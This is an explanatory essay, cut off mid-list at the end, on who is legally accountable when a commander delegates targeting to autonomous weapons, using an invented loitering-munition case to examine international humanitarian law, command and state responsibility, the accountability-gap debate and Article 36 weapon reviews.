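# Accountability for autonomous weapons when a commander delegates control

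## What a commander hands over, and to whom

Once activated, an autonomous weapon can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. A person, usually a military commander or someone acting for one, still decides to launch it and sets limits on the kind of target, the area and the duration. But nobody chooses the particular vehicle or building it hits. If it hits the wrong one, it is harder to say who must answer for the harm than after a rifle shot, because the last human decision may have come half an hour earlier and many kilometres away.

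Governments have debated autonomous weapons since 2013, chiefly under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts particular arms such as blinding lasers. Boulanin, Bruun and Goussac noted in 2021 that there was still no internationally agreed definition of autonomous weapons, in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, a study for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute. States did agree in 2019 on 11 guiding principles, among them that "accountability cannot be transferred to machines", which still leaves many people who could be held accountable.

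### Who selects the target

Much of the debate uses U.S. terms. *DoDD 3000.09* (2023), the U.S. Department of Defense's directive on autonomy in weapons, sorts weapons into three categories according to who selects the target and who can stop the strike.

A semi-autonomous weapon engages only the individual targets, or the specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. Its software may also find and track candidates, rank the selected targets, time the shot, and guide the warhead. An autonomous weapon also selects the targets. Boulanin and colleagues explain that its sensors scan the surroundings, and a match with a stored target profile triggers the strike. An operator-supervised autonomous weapon works the same way, but it is designed so that an operator can stop an engagement before the damage becomes unacceptable. It is still an autonomous weapon because it fires if the operator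 does nothing.

The line between semi-autonomous and autonomous weapons depends largely on the phrase "specific target group". Under the directive, a particular formation of enemy tanks is such a group, but a model of tank is not. An operator who picks out four tanks on a screen and sends munitions after them is therefore using a semi-autonomous weapon. If the operator sends the same munitions to look for tanks of that model, the weapon is autonomous. The online law journal Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* describes a hypothetical brigade that launches a drone swarm at a tank formation scouts spotted 20 minutes earlier. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered to find cover. The definition doesn't make clear whether the drones would still count as semi-autonomous if they then hunted for the tanks one by one.

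A weapon's engineering does not settle whether it is autonomous or semi-autonomous. The Altius drones of the American company Anduril can reportedly carry out a whole mission alone, but the company's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator makes the final decision on each target. Just Security observes that this makes a potentially autonomous weapon semi-autonomous in use. Other weapons do select their own targets, including the Israeli Harpy, which seeks out enemy radars and dates from the early 1990s. Outsiders disagree about how to classify the Turkish Kargu-2, which a 2021 UN report linked to attacks on retreating forces in Libya. Some analysts think it acted without an operator, but the manufacturer disputes that. Anyone trying to establish who was accountable for those attacks would first have to determine whether an operator was involved.

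These definitions may change. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive. No new version appears to have been published by early December.

### Software that only recommends

A decision-support system recommends or ranks targets for a person, who decides whether to attack. It might combine drone video with radio intercepts and give a staff officer a list of 20 vehicles in order of importance. It does not deliver force itself, so it falls outside all three categories of weapon, including semi-autonomous weapons. The officer could attack the top vehicle on the list with a semi-autonomous missile or an artillery shell, or decide not to attack.

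In principle, the difference matters a great deal for accountability, because a person approves each strike when a decision-support system is used, but in practice the difference can shrink. Boutin (2021), in *Legal Questions Related to the Use of Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a paper for a Dutch government advisory committee, points to automation bias, the tendency of operators to trust a system too much and follow its recommendations. If software has sifted millions of data points in a split second and the soldier has only moments to respond, the approval may be a formality. She also warns that the focus on autonomous weapons has drawn attention away from decision-support systems, which raise equally urgent legal questions.

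CSIS goes further and would treat the targeting software itself as a weapon system. This makes some sense where approval has become automatic, but using the same label for the software and the weapons makes it harder to see whether anybody looked at the target before the strike.

### An invented case

In a hypothetical case, a colonel authorises a major to release 12 loitering munitions, which are small drones with warheads that circle over an area until their sensors find a target and then dive into it. The colonel allows them to attack only air-defence vehicles, only within an area of 30 square kilometres, and only for 40 minutes. The major releases them, and one destroys a civilian truck and kills the driver.

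Since "air-defence vehicles" is a class of target rather than a particular group, these are autonomous weapons in the American sense. If an operator can call them off in flight, they are also operator-supervised. Twelve munitions searching for 40 minutes each make up to eight hours of searching in total, with 2.5 square kilometres for each munition, and no person chooses a target during that time. The directive calls what happened to the truck an "unintended engagement", meaning the use of force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not mean to target. The term does not assign blame. The cause might be a software fault, enemy jamming, a decoy, a badly drawn area, or a situation on the ground that nobody foresaw.

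### Authority, responsibility, accountability and liability

Four words tend to run together in discussions of such a case.

Authority is the right to give orders or use a weapon, which a superior can grant or withdraw. The major has authority to release the munitions because the colonel granted it, and the colonel can withdraw it at any time before launch.

A person is responsible for an outcome when it is properly attributed to them, legally or morally. Most people would think an artillery officer who misreads a map and shells a farm is morally responsible for the damage. Whether the officer is also criminally responsible depends on what the officer knew and intended.

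The person accountable for an outcome must explain it and bear the consequences. If a warship runs aground while the captain is asleep and a junior officer has the watch, the navy will still call on the captain to explain, and may relieve the captain of command.

Legal liability is narrower and covers only the consequences that the law imposes. A soldier who deliberately kills a prisoner can go to prison for a war crime. States can be liable too. According to Boulanin and colleagues, a state that commits an unlawful act must, among other duties, stop the act and make full reparation. Boutin stresses that these forms of liability exist side by side. The colonel's state could in principle owe compensation for an unlawful attack even if no individual had the knowledge or intent required for a criminal conviction.

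Official texts seldom distinguish between these terms. The US directive, as archived in AGORA's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), commits defence personnel to "remaining responsible" for the AI they develop and use. A US Senate committee's draft defence bill of June 2026 would require systems that let commanders and operators exercise "ultimate human responsibility over the use of force", according to Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). Neither phrase specifies whether the responsibility is moral or legal, or who must explain a driver's death to an inquiry.

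### Delegating to a person and delegating to a machine

Delegation means giving someone authority to act, or setting a machine to act, within stated limits. In the invented case, the colonel delegates to the major, who then delegates to 12 munitions.

The major can ask how much civilian traffic uses the roads, argue for a smaller area, or refuse an order that is plainly unlawful. If the major goes ahead recklessly, the army can discipline the major or hold a trial. Military organisation depends on subordinates being answerable in this way. Article 43 of *Additional Protocol I* (International Committee of the Red Cross, 1977), the main modern treaty on the conduct of attacks, requires armed forces to have a command that is responsible for its subordinates' conduct and an internal disciplinary system that enforces the law of armed conflict. The colonel who delegates to the major therefore adds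 a second person who can answer for the attack.

Handing control to the munitions adds no one who can be held accountable. A munition cannot judge that the colonel's order was wrong. It can break off an attack, but only within limits that engineers and commanders set in advance. American policy requires such limits, so a system that cannot complete an engagement within the intended time and area must end it or ask an operator for further input. Nor can anyone punish a munition. The Rome Statute, the treaty that governs the International Criminal Court, applies only to natural persons, as Boulanin and colleagues point out. Withdrawing a faulty munition from service may protect other drivers, but it does not hold anyone to account for what happened to this one.

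### The three rules of attack

The legal duties of the people in the case determine what they must answer for. The ICRC's *Main IHL rules governing hostilities* (2017) sets out three basic rules on the conduct of hostilities: distinction, proportionality and precautions. Additional Protocol I contains all three, and they are also customary law in both civil wars and wars between states.

The rule of distinction requires the parties to a conflict to distinguish civilians from combatants and civilian objects from military objectives, and to direct attacks only against combatants and military objectives. Civilians lose this protection only if they take a direct part in hostilities, and only for as long as they do. Fighters who are out of action, for instance because they have surrendered or are unconscious, are also protected. The main provisions are in Articles 48, 51 and 52 of the Protocol.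 The rule also forbids indiscriminate attacks, including those with a weapon that the attacker cannot direct at a specific military objective. In the invented case, the air-defence vehicles are lawful targets and the truck is not, so it matters a good deal how reliably the munitions can tell them apart.

A lawful attack may harm civilians incidentally, but the proportionality rule limits how much. Under Article 51(5)(b), an attack is unlawful if the attacker may expect it to cause civilian death, injury or damage that would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. The test is what was to be expected when the decision was made, so the driver's death does not by itself prove a breach. An autonomous weapon makes the forecast harder. In an ordinary strike, the colonel would weigh the military value of one known target against the expected harm to people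 near it. Here the colonel has to weigh targets not yet found, at unknown places and times, and the estimate must hold for the full 40 minutes.

Precautions are the practical steps that make the other two rules work. Article 57 requires constant care to spare civilians in all military operations. Those who plan or decide on an attack must do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective, and must choose means and methods that avoid civilian harm or at least minimise it. They must not launch an attack that they expect to be disproportionate, and they must cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that the harm would be excessive. They can meet this last duty only if a person or a system is in a position to notice such problems.

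States disagree over whether a commander may hand the judgements the law requires to a machine. Boulanin and colleagues find three positions. The first is that only humans can make these judgements, for which they cite, among others, a paper Venezuela submitted for the Non-Aligned Movement. The opposite view, for which they cite papers by Israel, Russia and the United States, is that the law is mainly concerned with effects, so machines could in theory do part of the judging if fewer civilians died as a result. In the middle position, held for example by Australia, Germany and the United Kingdom, humans alone carry the legal duties but may rely on machines to fulfil them, and perhaps ought to where machines do it better. The 2019 principle on accountability keeps a human answerable but leaves open how much of the judgement that human may hand over.

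### The people in the chain

Boutin divides the life of an autonomous weapon into development, procurement and deployment, and different people make decisions at each stage. For the 12 munitions, with some details from American practice, they would include:

- the developers, who write the software and set the profile by which it recognises an air-defence vehicle;
- the testers, who measure how it performs in realistic conditions, including against an enemy who adapts;
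- the officials who buy the weapon and approve it for use, and the lawyers who review whether it is lawful;
- the trainers, who teach operators and commanders what the system can and cannot do;
- the colonel's legal adviser, a military lawyer who advises on the law of armed conflict;
- the colonel, who authorises the release and sets its limits;
- the major, who decides whether and when to release the munitions within those limits;
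- the operator, who launches them and may be able to watch or stop them.

The operator comes last and is closest to the harm, and so is easy to blame. Boutin thinks this would often be a mistake, because operators may have little real control over a complex system, and the most important decisions may be made much earlier, in design and testing. Blaming the developers is also difficult, because they work far from the battlefield and long before the attack. She argues that holding them criminally liable for anything short of intentional wrongdoing would probably make them scapegoats.

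Boulanin and colleagues report two readings of the law. One places the duty to comply on a single person, normally the commander, who is best placed to judge the circumstances of a particular attack. The other spreads it over everyone in the chain of command who contributes to the targeting. They cite the same German government paper in support of both, which suggests how unsettled the matter is. Even the first reading does not identify one person in the invented case, because it places the duty on whoever both authorises the launch and administers the weapon's operation. The colonel authorised the launch, but the major administered at least part of the operation.

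## How the law holds a commander responsible for an autonomous weapon

If the colonel in the invented case neglects a feasible precaution and the driver dies as a result, the colonel's state may have violated the law of armed conflict, but international law does not treat the neglect in itself as a war crime. To convict the colonel personally, a prosecutor must show either that the colonel took part in a crime, for instance by ordering an unlawful attack, or that the colonel bears command responsibility, which is a superior's criminal liability for failing to prevent or punish crimes by subordinates. Either case depends heavily on what the colonel knew.

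Bo (2025), in *Countering the “Humans vs. AWS” Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps*, found no prosecutions so far for war crimes committed with autonomous weapons or other AI-enabled targeting systems. Lawyers therefore argue from older cases about prison guards, militias and artillery.

### Four versions of the invented case

Suppose the colonel's staff normally expects 20 civilian vehicles in the area during the 40 minutes, and each passes under the munitions' sensors once. Suppose also that the munitions mistake one civilian vehicle in 100 for an air-defence vehicle. If the mistakes are independent, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18 per cent.

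The attack could become much more dangerous in any of four ways. In the heavy-traffic version, the staff warns the colonel to expect 200 civilian vehicles, and the colonel goes ahead anyway. In the false-rate version, a test report gives the error rate as 1 in 100 when it is really 1 in 10. In the wider-area version, the major doubles the area to 60 square kilometres without permission, which adds a main road carrying another 180 vehicles. In the changed-software version, the error rate was 1 in 100 when lawyers reviewed the weapon, but a later update raised it to 1 in 10 and nobody told the colonel.

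| Version | What the colonel expects | What is true | Actual chance of at least one mistaken attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy traffic | 200 vehicles, 1 error in 100 | The same | 87% |
| False rate | 20 vehicles, 1 error in 100 | 20 vehicles, 1 error in 10 | 88% |
| Wider area | 20 vehicles, 1 error in 100 | 200 vehicles, 1 error in 100 | 87% |
| Changed software | 20 vehicles, 1 error in 100 | 20 vehicles, 1 error in 10 | 88% |

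The danger to civilians is almost identical each time, with an average of two mistaken attacks. What differs is who knew about it.

### Liability for the commander's own act

Under Article 30 of the *Rome Statute*, a person is criminally responsible only if they acted with intent and knowledge, unless another provision sets a different standard. People intend a consequence if they mean to cause it or are aware that it will occur in the ordinary course of events. In 2014, in the case of the Congolese militia leader Thomas Lubanga, the court's appeals judges took the awareness test to require virtual certainty (Spadaro, 2023, *A Weapon is No Subordinate*). The colonel in the heavy-traffic version faced an 87 per cent chance of a mistaken attack, which is high but short of virtual certainty. With the same munitions, the chance would reach 99 per cent only if there were about 460 civilian vehicles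 in the area.

The prosecutor's choice of charge also matters. Intentionally directing an attack against civilians is a war crime, but in 2008 a pre-trial chamber of the court held that it requires direct intent, so the attacker must mean to attack civilians. The colonel meant to attack air-defence vehicles. Launching an attack knowing that it will cause clearly excessive civilian harm is a separate crime. If the two expected mistakes would probably kill two or three people, and destroying the air defences would let aircraft evacuate a besieged garrison, a court might not find the harm excessive.

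A prosecutor would have a better chance if recklessness were enough, meaning that the commander knew of a risk of harm and took it without good reason. Lawyers disagree about whether recklessness suffices for a war crime, and Bo, Bruun and Boulanin (2022), in *Retaining Human Responsibility in the Development and Use of Autonomous Weapon Systems*, expect unpredictable weapons to revive the dispute. Article 30 of the Rome Statute seems to exclude recklessness generally. But Additional Protocol I makes it a grave breach to attack civilians "wilfully", and under the Red Cross commentary on the Protocol, that word covers recklessness. The UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia adopted the same reading in 2003, when it convicted Stanislav Galić, a general who had commanded the forces besieging Sarajevo. Heller (2023), a scholar of international criminal law, accepts in *The Concept of “the Human”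 in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* that recklessness is sometimes enough under customary law.

Autonomous weapons strengthen the case for punishing recklessness. People who launch them will seldom be certain that the weapon will hit a civilian, so a rule that requires near certainty would excuse almost every careless launch. But every attack near civilians carries some risk, and a court would need a way to tell unjustified risks from acceptable ones. Bo points out that states have not agreed on what error rate would make an autonomous weapon indiscriminate, or even on how to measure accuracy. Still, the colonel who sent the munitions into heavy traffic knew that a mistake was far more likely than not. A court that accepts recklessness could convict on those facts if there was no good reason for the risk, although the International Criminal Court probably could not.

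The colonel has a much better defence in the false-rate and changed-software versions, because an honest mistake about the facts rules out intent, knowledge and recklessness. In one of Heller's examples, a soldier attacks a Red Cross ambulance, honestly believing it is an enemy tank. No court can convict the soldier of a war crime, even if the mistake was grossly negligent. A war crimes court would therefore give little weight to the fact that a more careful colonel would have asked who ran the tests. The colonel knew of an 18 per cent risk, and a court that accepts recklessness as grounds for guilt could ask whether that risk was justified, but it could not blame the colonel for the other 70 percentage points. In the wider-area version, the major, not the colonel, ordered the attack that took place. If the major knew about the traffic on the road, the major is in much the same position as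 the colonel who ignored the warning about heavy traffic.

A prosecutor must prove that the accused carried out the criminal act as well as that they had a guilty mind. Paola Gaeta, another specialist in international criminal law, doubts that a prohibited attack caused by a fault in the system is clearly the commander's act. According to Justice in Conflict's *Algorithms, Automation and Accountability* (2025), she would adapt indirect perpetration, which covers people who commit crimes through someone else. The weapon would count as an "unwitting intermediary", and its user would be liable if they had enough control over the circumstances and foresaw the likely outcome. This would settle whose act the attack was, but a colonel who relied on a false error rate would still not be liable, because they did not foresee the outcome.

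Bo expects prosecutors to focus less on people's actions and more on their omissions. If people mainly supervise a system, civilian deaths will often result from a failure to supervise it. An operator who sees a munition turn towards a truck and does nothing might be directly liable for that omission. The operator's superior would be liable under the separate doctrine of command responsibility, which requires that someone else has committed a crime.

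### Command responsibility

Prosecutors often turn to command responsibility when they cannot prove that a leader ordered or helped with a crime. Its treaty basis is Additional Protocol I. Under Article 86, a subordinate's breach does not absolve superiors if they knew, or had information that should have led them to conclude, that it was happening or about to happen, and did not take all feasible measures to prevent or repress it. The ICRC's *Command Responsibility and Failure to Act* explains that Article 87 requires military commanders to prevent grave breaches by their subordinates and, where necessary, to suppress them and report them to the authorities. Article 28 of the *Rome Statute* makes commanders criminally liable for crimes by forces under their effective control when the crimes result from a failure to control those forces properly.

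Effective control means the actual ability to prevent or punish a subordinate's crimes. The leading case concerns a prison camp at Čelebići in Bosnia, where guards killed and tortured detainees in 1992. The Yugoslavia tribunal convicted the camp's commander, Zdravko Mucić, because he had real power over the guards, whatever his formal position. It acquitted Zejnil Delalić, who coordinated Bosnian government forces in the area, because he had influence but did not control the guards. In 2001 the appeals chamber agreed that influence was not enough.

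The International Criminal Court took a similar approach to Jean-Pierre Bemba, a Congolese politician whose militia murdered, raped and looted in the Central African Republic in 2002 and 2003. Its 2016 trial judgment lists ten signs of effective control. They include the power to issue orders and make sure troops follow them, to discipline or remove people, to send troops into combat and withdraw them, and to control their weapons and money. The colonel in the invented case has most of these powers over the major.

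The knowledge requirement varies between courts. The Yugoslavia tribunal's statute covered superiors who knew or "had reason to know" of a crime. The Čelebići appeals chamber held that this wording protected commanders who had received no information to put them on notice, even if they had made little effort to find out. Article 28 of the Rome Statute covers military commanders who "should have known", and in 2009 a pre-trial chamber in the Bemba case took this to include an active duty to inquire. If the major had knowingly hit civilian traffic on an earlier mission and a report of it had reached the colonel, the colonel would be on notice under either standard. If the colonel never asked for reports, the Čelebići standard might well protect the colonel, but the Rome Statute might not.

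A commander who knows, or should have known, of crimes by their troops must take all necessary and reasonable measures. The Bemba trial judgment defines necessary measures as those suited to preventing or repressing the crimes or bringing them before the authorities, and reasonable measures as those within the commander's actual power. Examples include training troops in the law, demanding reports on whether they complied with it, and planning operations to make particular crimes less likely. The trial judges convicted Bemba, but the appeals chamber acquitted him in 2018 by three votes to two. The majority found that the trial judges had paid too little attention to the difficulty of investigating troops in a foreign country. Lawyers still use the trial judgment's definitions, but after the acquittal it would be risky to assume that a distant commander must do everything that looks useful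 in hindsight.

In the wider-area version, a prosecutor could use command responsibility against the colonel only if the major had committed a crime. If the major wanted the munitions to hit the traffic on the road, the attack was a crime, and the colonel must be able to show reasonable efforts to prevent it and to punish or report it afterwards. If the major was merely careless, there is no war crime for which the colonel could be liable, though the colonel can still discipline the major for exceeding the limits. If the major knew of the 87 per cent risk and took it, the colonel's liability would depend on the same dispute over recklessness as the major's own.

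### Why a munition is not a subordinate

The colonel can send the munitions out, limit where they go and withdraw them from service, so a commander's relationship to an autonomous weapon looks a little like command. Russell Buchan and Nicholas Tsagourias argue that it is close enough for command responsibility to apply because, as Spadaro reports their argument, a commander's control over such a weapon "resembles and replicates" control over soldiers. They also address the problem that a machine cannot have a guilty mind. On one view of the law, a superior can be liable even when the subordinate has an excuse, such as diminished mental capacity. Buchan and Tsagourias infer that the prohibited act is enough, so a munition that attacks a civilian truck could make its commander liable even if nobody had criminal intent. Gabriel Hallevy goes further. As Justice in Conflict describes his more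 radical proposal, some systems may have an "algorithmic mens rea", a guilty mind in the form of patterns of behaviour embedded in their code.

Spadaro rejects the comparison with soldiers. Commanders decide where and when to use every weapon, but that does not make an artillery shell a subordinate. Many of the signs of effective control in the Bemba judgment, such as promotion and discipline, make sense only for people. The argument from excuses is also weak, because an excuse applies only to someone who could otherwise be guilty, and a machine never could be. She concludes that a person must have committed the underlying crime in full, including the mental element. This seems to describe current law correctly, and Heller notes that nearly all scholars agree that a machine cannot be the subordinate.

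Human Rights Watch's *Mind the Gap* (2015), which calls for a ban on fully autonomous weapons, gives further reasons why the doctrine fits these weapons badly. A commander cannot punish a robot, and may also be unable to prevent its unlawful acts if communications fail or it acts too fast for anyone to stop it. It is also unclear whether a robot that mistakes a civilian for a combatant puts its commander on notice about that robot alone or about every robot with the same programming. The broader notice makes more sense in the invented case, because the 12 munitions share their software and the fault that killed one driver is probably present in all of them.

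States could change the law by amending the Rome Statute, by making a new treaty or gradually through their own practice. The best argument for changing it is that commanders would have a reason to examine a weapon before they use it. Gerald Mako makes this case in the Lieber Institute's *Legal Accountability for AI-Driven Autonomous Weapons* (2026). He describes command responsibility as a key mechanism that already covers commanders who knew or should have known that a system was likely to commit violations. But earlier in the article he writes that the doctrine fails for autonomous weapons because they are not part of a human hierarchy. He is really proposing a different rule, which would make it a crime to deploy a weapon with foreseeable, serious defects, whether or not any subordinate had committed a crime.

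Spadaro objects that such a rule would punish negligence and make anyone nominally in control liable, contrary to the principle of no punishment without guilt. The strength of this objection depends on how states write the rule. It would be unfair to imprison the colonel because of a secret software update, but much less unfair to punish a colonel who had read that the munitions attacked one civilian vehicle in ten and released them without asking questions. But a rule against recklessness would already cover that second colonel.

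Command responsibility still applies to the people who use the weapons. Spadaro infers from it that a superior should make sure operators know how the system can fail and how to deactivate it, set limits on where and when they use it, and obtain reports afterwards. After a first unlawful malfunction, both operator and superior are on notice, and the superior may have to stop all use of the system until it is fixed. The colonel would find it much harder to plead ignorance after letting the major release another 12 munitions the next day without any investigation.

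### State responsibility

A state can be responsible even if no individual is guilty. Bo and colleagues explain that a state agent's violation of any applicable rule of the law of armed conflict can, in theory, make the state responsible. An individual's conviction or acquittal doesn't change this, since Article 25 of the *Rome Statute* leaves the responsibility of states unaffected. A state also answers for members of its armed forces who exceed their orders, so in the wider-area version it could not use the major's lack of permission as a defense.

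Writers disagree about whether an autonomous weapon's conduct counts as the state's. Mako thinks unpredictable actions are hard to attribute to a state when nobody specifically directed them. *Military Artificial Intelligence and the Principle of Distinction* (2022) argues that the state always remains responsible through the commander who authorised the weapon's use. For possible future systems that rewrite their own rules of operation beyond any set framework, it proposes treating them as agents of the state, much like its official organs. The munitions in the invented case would not need this treatment, because officers of the state released them. It is hard to see why the state should answer for a shell that lands in the wrong place but not for a munition that selects the wrong truck.

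It is harder to establish whether the state broke a rule at all. In the heavy-traffic version, the case against the state is fairly strong if the colonel could have waited until the road was quieter, because commanders must take feasible precautions. The wider-area version is similar, with the major in the colonel's place. In the version with the false error rate, the state might argue that the colonel made a reasonable mistake, but that defence would be weak if the state's own testers had written the false report. In the changed-software version, the most likely breach is the failure to review the updated weapon or to tell the colonel about the change. Either failure could make the state responsible even if everyone involved believed the update was harmless.

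The driver's family may still get nothing. Human Rights Watch found that the United States would probably be immune in its own courts from civil claims that involve combat activities, arise in foreign countries or challenge policy decisions such as the choice of weapon. Relatives of people killed aboard Iran Air Flight 655, which the warship USS Vincennes shot down, sued the United States, but its immunity for combat activities blocked their claim. A fund that paid victims without proof of fault would avoid some of these obstacles, but Human Rights Watch does not regard compensation alone as accountability, because it does not punish anyone or recognise that someone wronged the victim.

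### Whether autonomous weapons create an accountability gap

Human Rights Watch concluded in 2015 that commanders would escape criminal liability in most cases. It accepted that a person who deliberately used a robot to kill civilians would be guilty, and that the user's state could be held responsible relatively easily. It was concerned about weapons that attack civilians in ways nobody intended or foresaw. A court can try a human soldier who commits a crime even if the commander knew nothing about it, but when a robot carries out such an attack there is nobody to try. The robot might also repeat the attack several times before any commander is on notice.

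Heller replies that an accountability gap is a reason to prohibit autonomous weapons only if it is larger than the gap that already exists with human soldiers. Soldiers who kill civilians through accidents or honest mistakes commit no war crime, and neither do their commanders. If a normally reliable cruise missile malfunctions and hits a village, or wind carries bombs from a military base into a nearby civilian area, no court can convict anyone for that either. To show how common honest mistakes are, he cites an estimate by the analyst Larry Lewis that misidentification caused half of all civilian casualties in Afghanistan.

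The two sides are partly comparing different things. Human Rights Watch compares a robot with a soldier who commits a crime, while Heller compares it with a soldier who makes a mistake. Heller's comparison fits better when a munition misidentifies a truck as an air-defence vehicle, but it does not help much in the heavy-traffic version, where the colonel knew the danger. Heller would hold people liable if they were aware that a war crime *could* result, but this depends on the court accepting recklessness as a basis for liability. At the International Criminal Court the colonel would probably go free, as Human Rights Watch would predict. The colonel would also probably go free after ordering an artillery strike with an 87 per cent chance of killing a civilian by mistake, so the gap comes from the law on risk rather than the weapon's autonomy.

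The wider-area version supports Heller's argument more clearly. If a major disobeys the limits of an order, courts can deal with the case as they would if the major had used mortars. Heller also has an answer if investigators cannot establish who widened the area. In the case of Naser Orić, a Bosnian commander, the Yugoslavia tribunal held that prosecutors need not identify individual perpetrators if they can show that the perpetrators belonged to a group under the superior's control.

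Many people contribute to an autonomous weapon, and critics fear that they will all blame each other. Heller thinks the number of people may make accountability easier, because at least one of them may have known about the problem. In his example, a weapon mistakes police uniforms for military ones. The officer who launched it did not know this could happen, but the programmer did, and Heller says a court could convict the programmer of aiding and abetting. This looks doubtful, since aiding and abetting normally requires that someone else committed a crime, and the officer did not. If a tester falsified the weapon's error rate to save a contract, national law might punish the tester for fraud or for making a false official report. A war crimes conviction is much less likely, because the tester may not have wanted or expected anyone to die.

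Human Rights Watch's argument is strongest in the changed-software version. If the programmers had no idea that their update would make the munitions attack trucks, there may be no guilty individual. Heller can fairly compare this to the malfunctioning cruise missile. But a faulty part usually affects one missile or one batch, whereas a software update can change every munition in an army's stock overnight. If 50 units released 12 munitions each before anyone noticed the fault, and conditions were otherwise the same, they would carry out about 100 mistaken attacks, and possibly nobody would be criminally liable for any of them. Heller's own test is whether this happens more often than unpunished mistakes by soldiers, and there is not enough evidence to say. In his reply to critics, *The Fetishization of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (2025), Heller puts the burden on the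 state that wants to use the weapon to show that the weapon complies with the law at least as well as soldiers would in the same combat situation.

Bo rejects the existing gap as a fair baseline. She agrees that nobody answers for many of the deaths wars already cause, but thinks this is partly a choice, because the law mainly criminalises intended harm and governments seldom want to pursue the rest. She also warns that courts might close the gap by convicting the wrong person. Studies of aviation accidents found that people kept blaming the pilot as automated systems took over more of the flying. The operator who launched the 12 munitions could be blamed in the same way, although in the changed-software version the decisive error was somebody's failure to test and review an update.

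## Legal review and approval of the weapon before it is issued

In the changed-software version of the invented case, the faulty update got through a check that should happen long before any colonel uses the munitions. When a state that has joined Additional Protocol I studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, means or method of warfare, Article 36 requires it to determine whether international law would prohibit its use "in some or all circumstances". Lawyers call this an Article 36 review.

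Geoffrey Corn, an American law professor and former army lawyer, complained in *Autonomous weapons systems* (2016) that very few states had a robust programme for these reviews. He suspects that many governments bought foreign weapons and assumed the manufacturer's country had already checked them. The Protocol does not allow this shortcut, which can also lead to the wrong conclusion because states have accepted different treaties. The United States, for example, never joined the treaty that bans anti-personnel mines, so a mine that is lawful for American forces may be unlawful for a buyer. The United States has not joined the Protocol either, but it has required its own legal reviews since the mid-1970s. Corn thinks the duty to review weapons arguably binds every state as customary law.

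### What the reviewers need to know

Reviewers check whether a treaty bans the weapon outright, as one bans chemical weapons, and then apply the general rules. A weapon is unlawful if it inevitably causes suffering that serves no military purpose, or if its users cannot aim it at a specific military objective or limit its effects as the law requires. The Protocol also forbids weapons that would do widespread, long-term and severe damage to the natural environment. The 12 munitions carry ordinary warheads, so their review would mainly concern how well they distinguish an air-defence vehicle from anything else on the road.

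Article 36 gives almost no guidance on how to review a weapon. Corn proposes that the military first define the weapon's "task and purpose", as commanders do when they give orders to a unit. An autonomous munition's task might be to find and destroy air-defence vehicles in thinly populated country, and its purpose to open a route for aircraft. The lawyers then know which use they are judging. They also need to understand the technology well enough to question the engineers.

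A small test can also understate a weapon's error rate. Suppose testers drive 100 civilian vehicles past the munitions' sensors and record one mistake. If the true error rate were 4.7 in 100, about one such test in 20 would still produce one mistake or none. At that rate, the chance of at least one mistaken attack among the 20 vehicles the colonel expects would be about 62 per cent, compared with 18 per cent if the true rate were 1 in 100. To be 95 per cent confident that the rate is below 1 in 100, the testers would need about 300 vehicles in a row without a mistake. Even then, a test using clean family cars in a desert would reveal little about how the weapon would respond to muddy trucks loaded with pipes.

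Reviewers can reject a weapon, approve it, or approve it only for certain uses. Corn compares two older weapons to show why the intended use matters. An anti-personnel mine explodes under whoever steps on it. The Phalanx, a gun that protects American warships, fires automatically at incoming missiles. Neither can judge whether its target is lawful. Corn argues that the Phalanx avoided the widespread condemnation that the mine met because a fast, low-flying object heading for a warship is very likely to be an attack.

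The reviewers could treat the munitions the same way, approving them only against air-defence vehicles and only where the staff expects no more than 25 civilian vehicles to pass under the sensors. If the error rate really is 1 in 100, this would keep the chance of a mistaken attack to about 22 per cent.

### Why approval of a weapon does not make an attack lawful

Reviewers judge a weapon by its expected use, often years before anyone fires it, so they cannot know who will be nearby when it is used. A rifle would pass any review, but a soldier can still murder a prisoner with it. In the heavy-traffic version, the munitions perform exactly as the tests predicted, and the attack is dangerous because 200 civilian vehicles are present. Only the people planning the attack can weigh that danger against the value of the targets.

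An attack within the reviewers' limits can still be unlawful. The colonel could breach the rules on proportionality or precautions if the staff expects only 10 vehicles but knows that one is a full bus, or if waiting an hour would clear the road without any military disadvantage.

The limits only help if the colonel sees them, so someone has to include them in, for instance, the operating manual or the form that staff fill in before each mission. Engineers can build some limits into the weapon, so that it rejects a search area above a certain size. A limit on traffic is harder to build in because the munition may not be able to measure how busy the road is. If nobody tells the colonel about the 25-vehicle limit, that ignorance may help the colonel's defence in a criminal trial, but it would strengthen the case that the state failed to take feasible precautions.

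### The American rules on design and testing

The Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires lawyers to review every autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon that the department intends to buy or modify. It also sets requirements for design and testing, and requires senior officials to approve some weapons. It replaced a 2012 version.

Its central design rule is that a weapon must let the people who command and operate it exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), a briefing for the US Congress, explains that this means broader human involvement in decisions about how, when, where and why to use the weapon, not manual control of it. The briefing quotes a 2018 government paper that calls "appropriate" a flexible term, because the right level of judgement varies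 between weapons, kinds of warfare and even functions of the same weapon. The colonel's choice of 30 square kilometres and 40 minutes might therefore satisfy the rule, although nobody chose the truck. This flexibility lets one rule cover both a ship's gun and a drone swarm, but it makes a breach hard to prove. The people who authorise or use the weapon have a separate duty of "appropriate care".

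Testers must try the weapon in realistic conditions and look for behaviour that nobody anticipated. The directive says that minimising failures means reducing unintended engagements to "acceptable levels" while still achieving the mission, not getting the risk as low as possible by never attacking anything. It sets no maximum error rate, so it does not by itself settle whether munitions that mistake one civilian vehicle in 100 for a target are acceptable. More precise figures may exist elsewhere, because an under secretary of defense oversees work on minimum thresholds for risk and reliability.

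### Which weapons need senior approval

A flowchart in the directive helps officials decide whether a weapon needs a senior review on top of the ordinary legal review and tests. It does not need one if any of the following is true:

- An earlier senior approval already covers it, because it does not differ substantially from what the officials approved.
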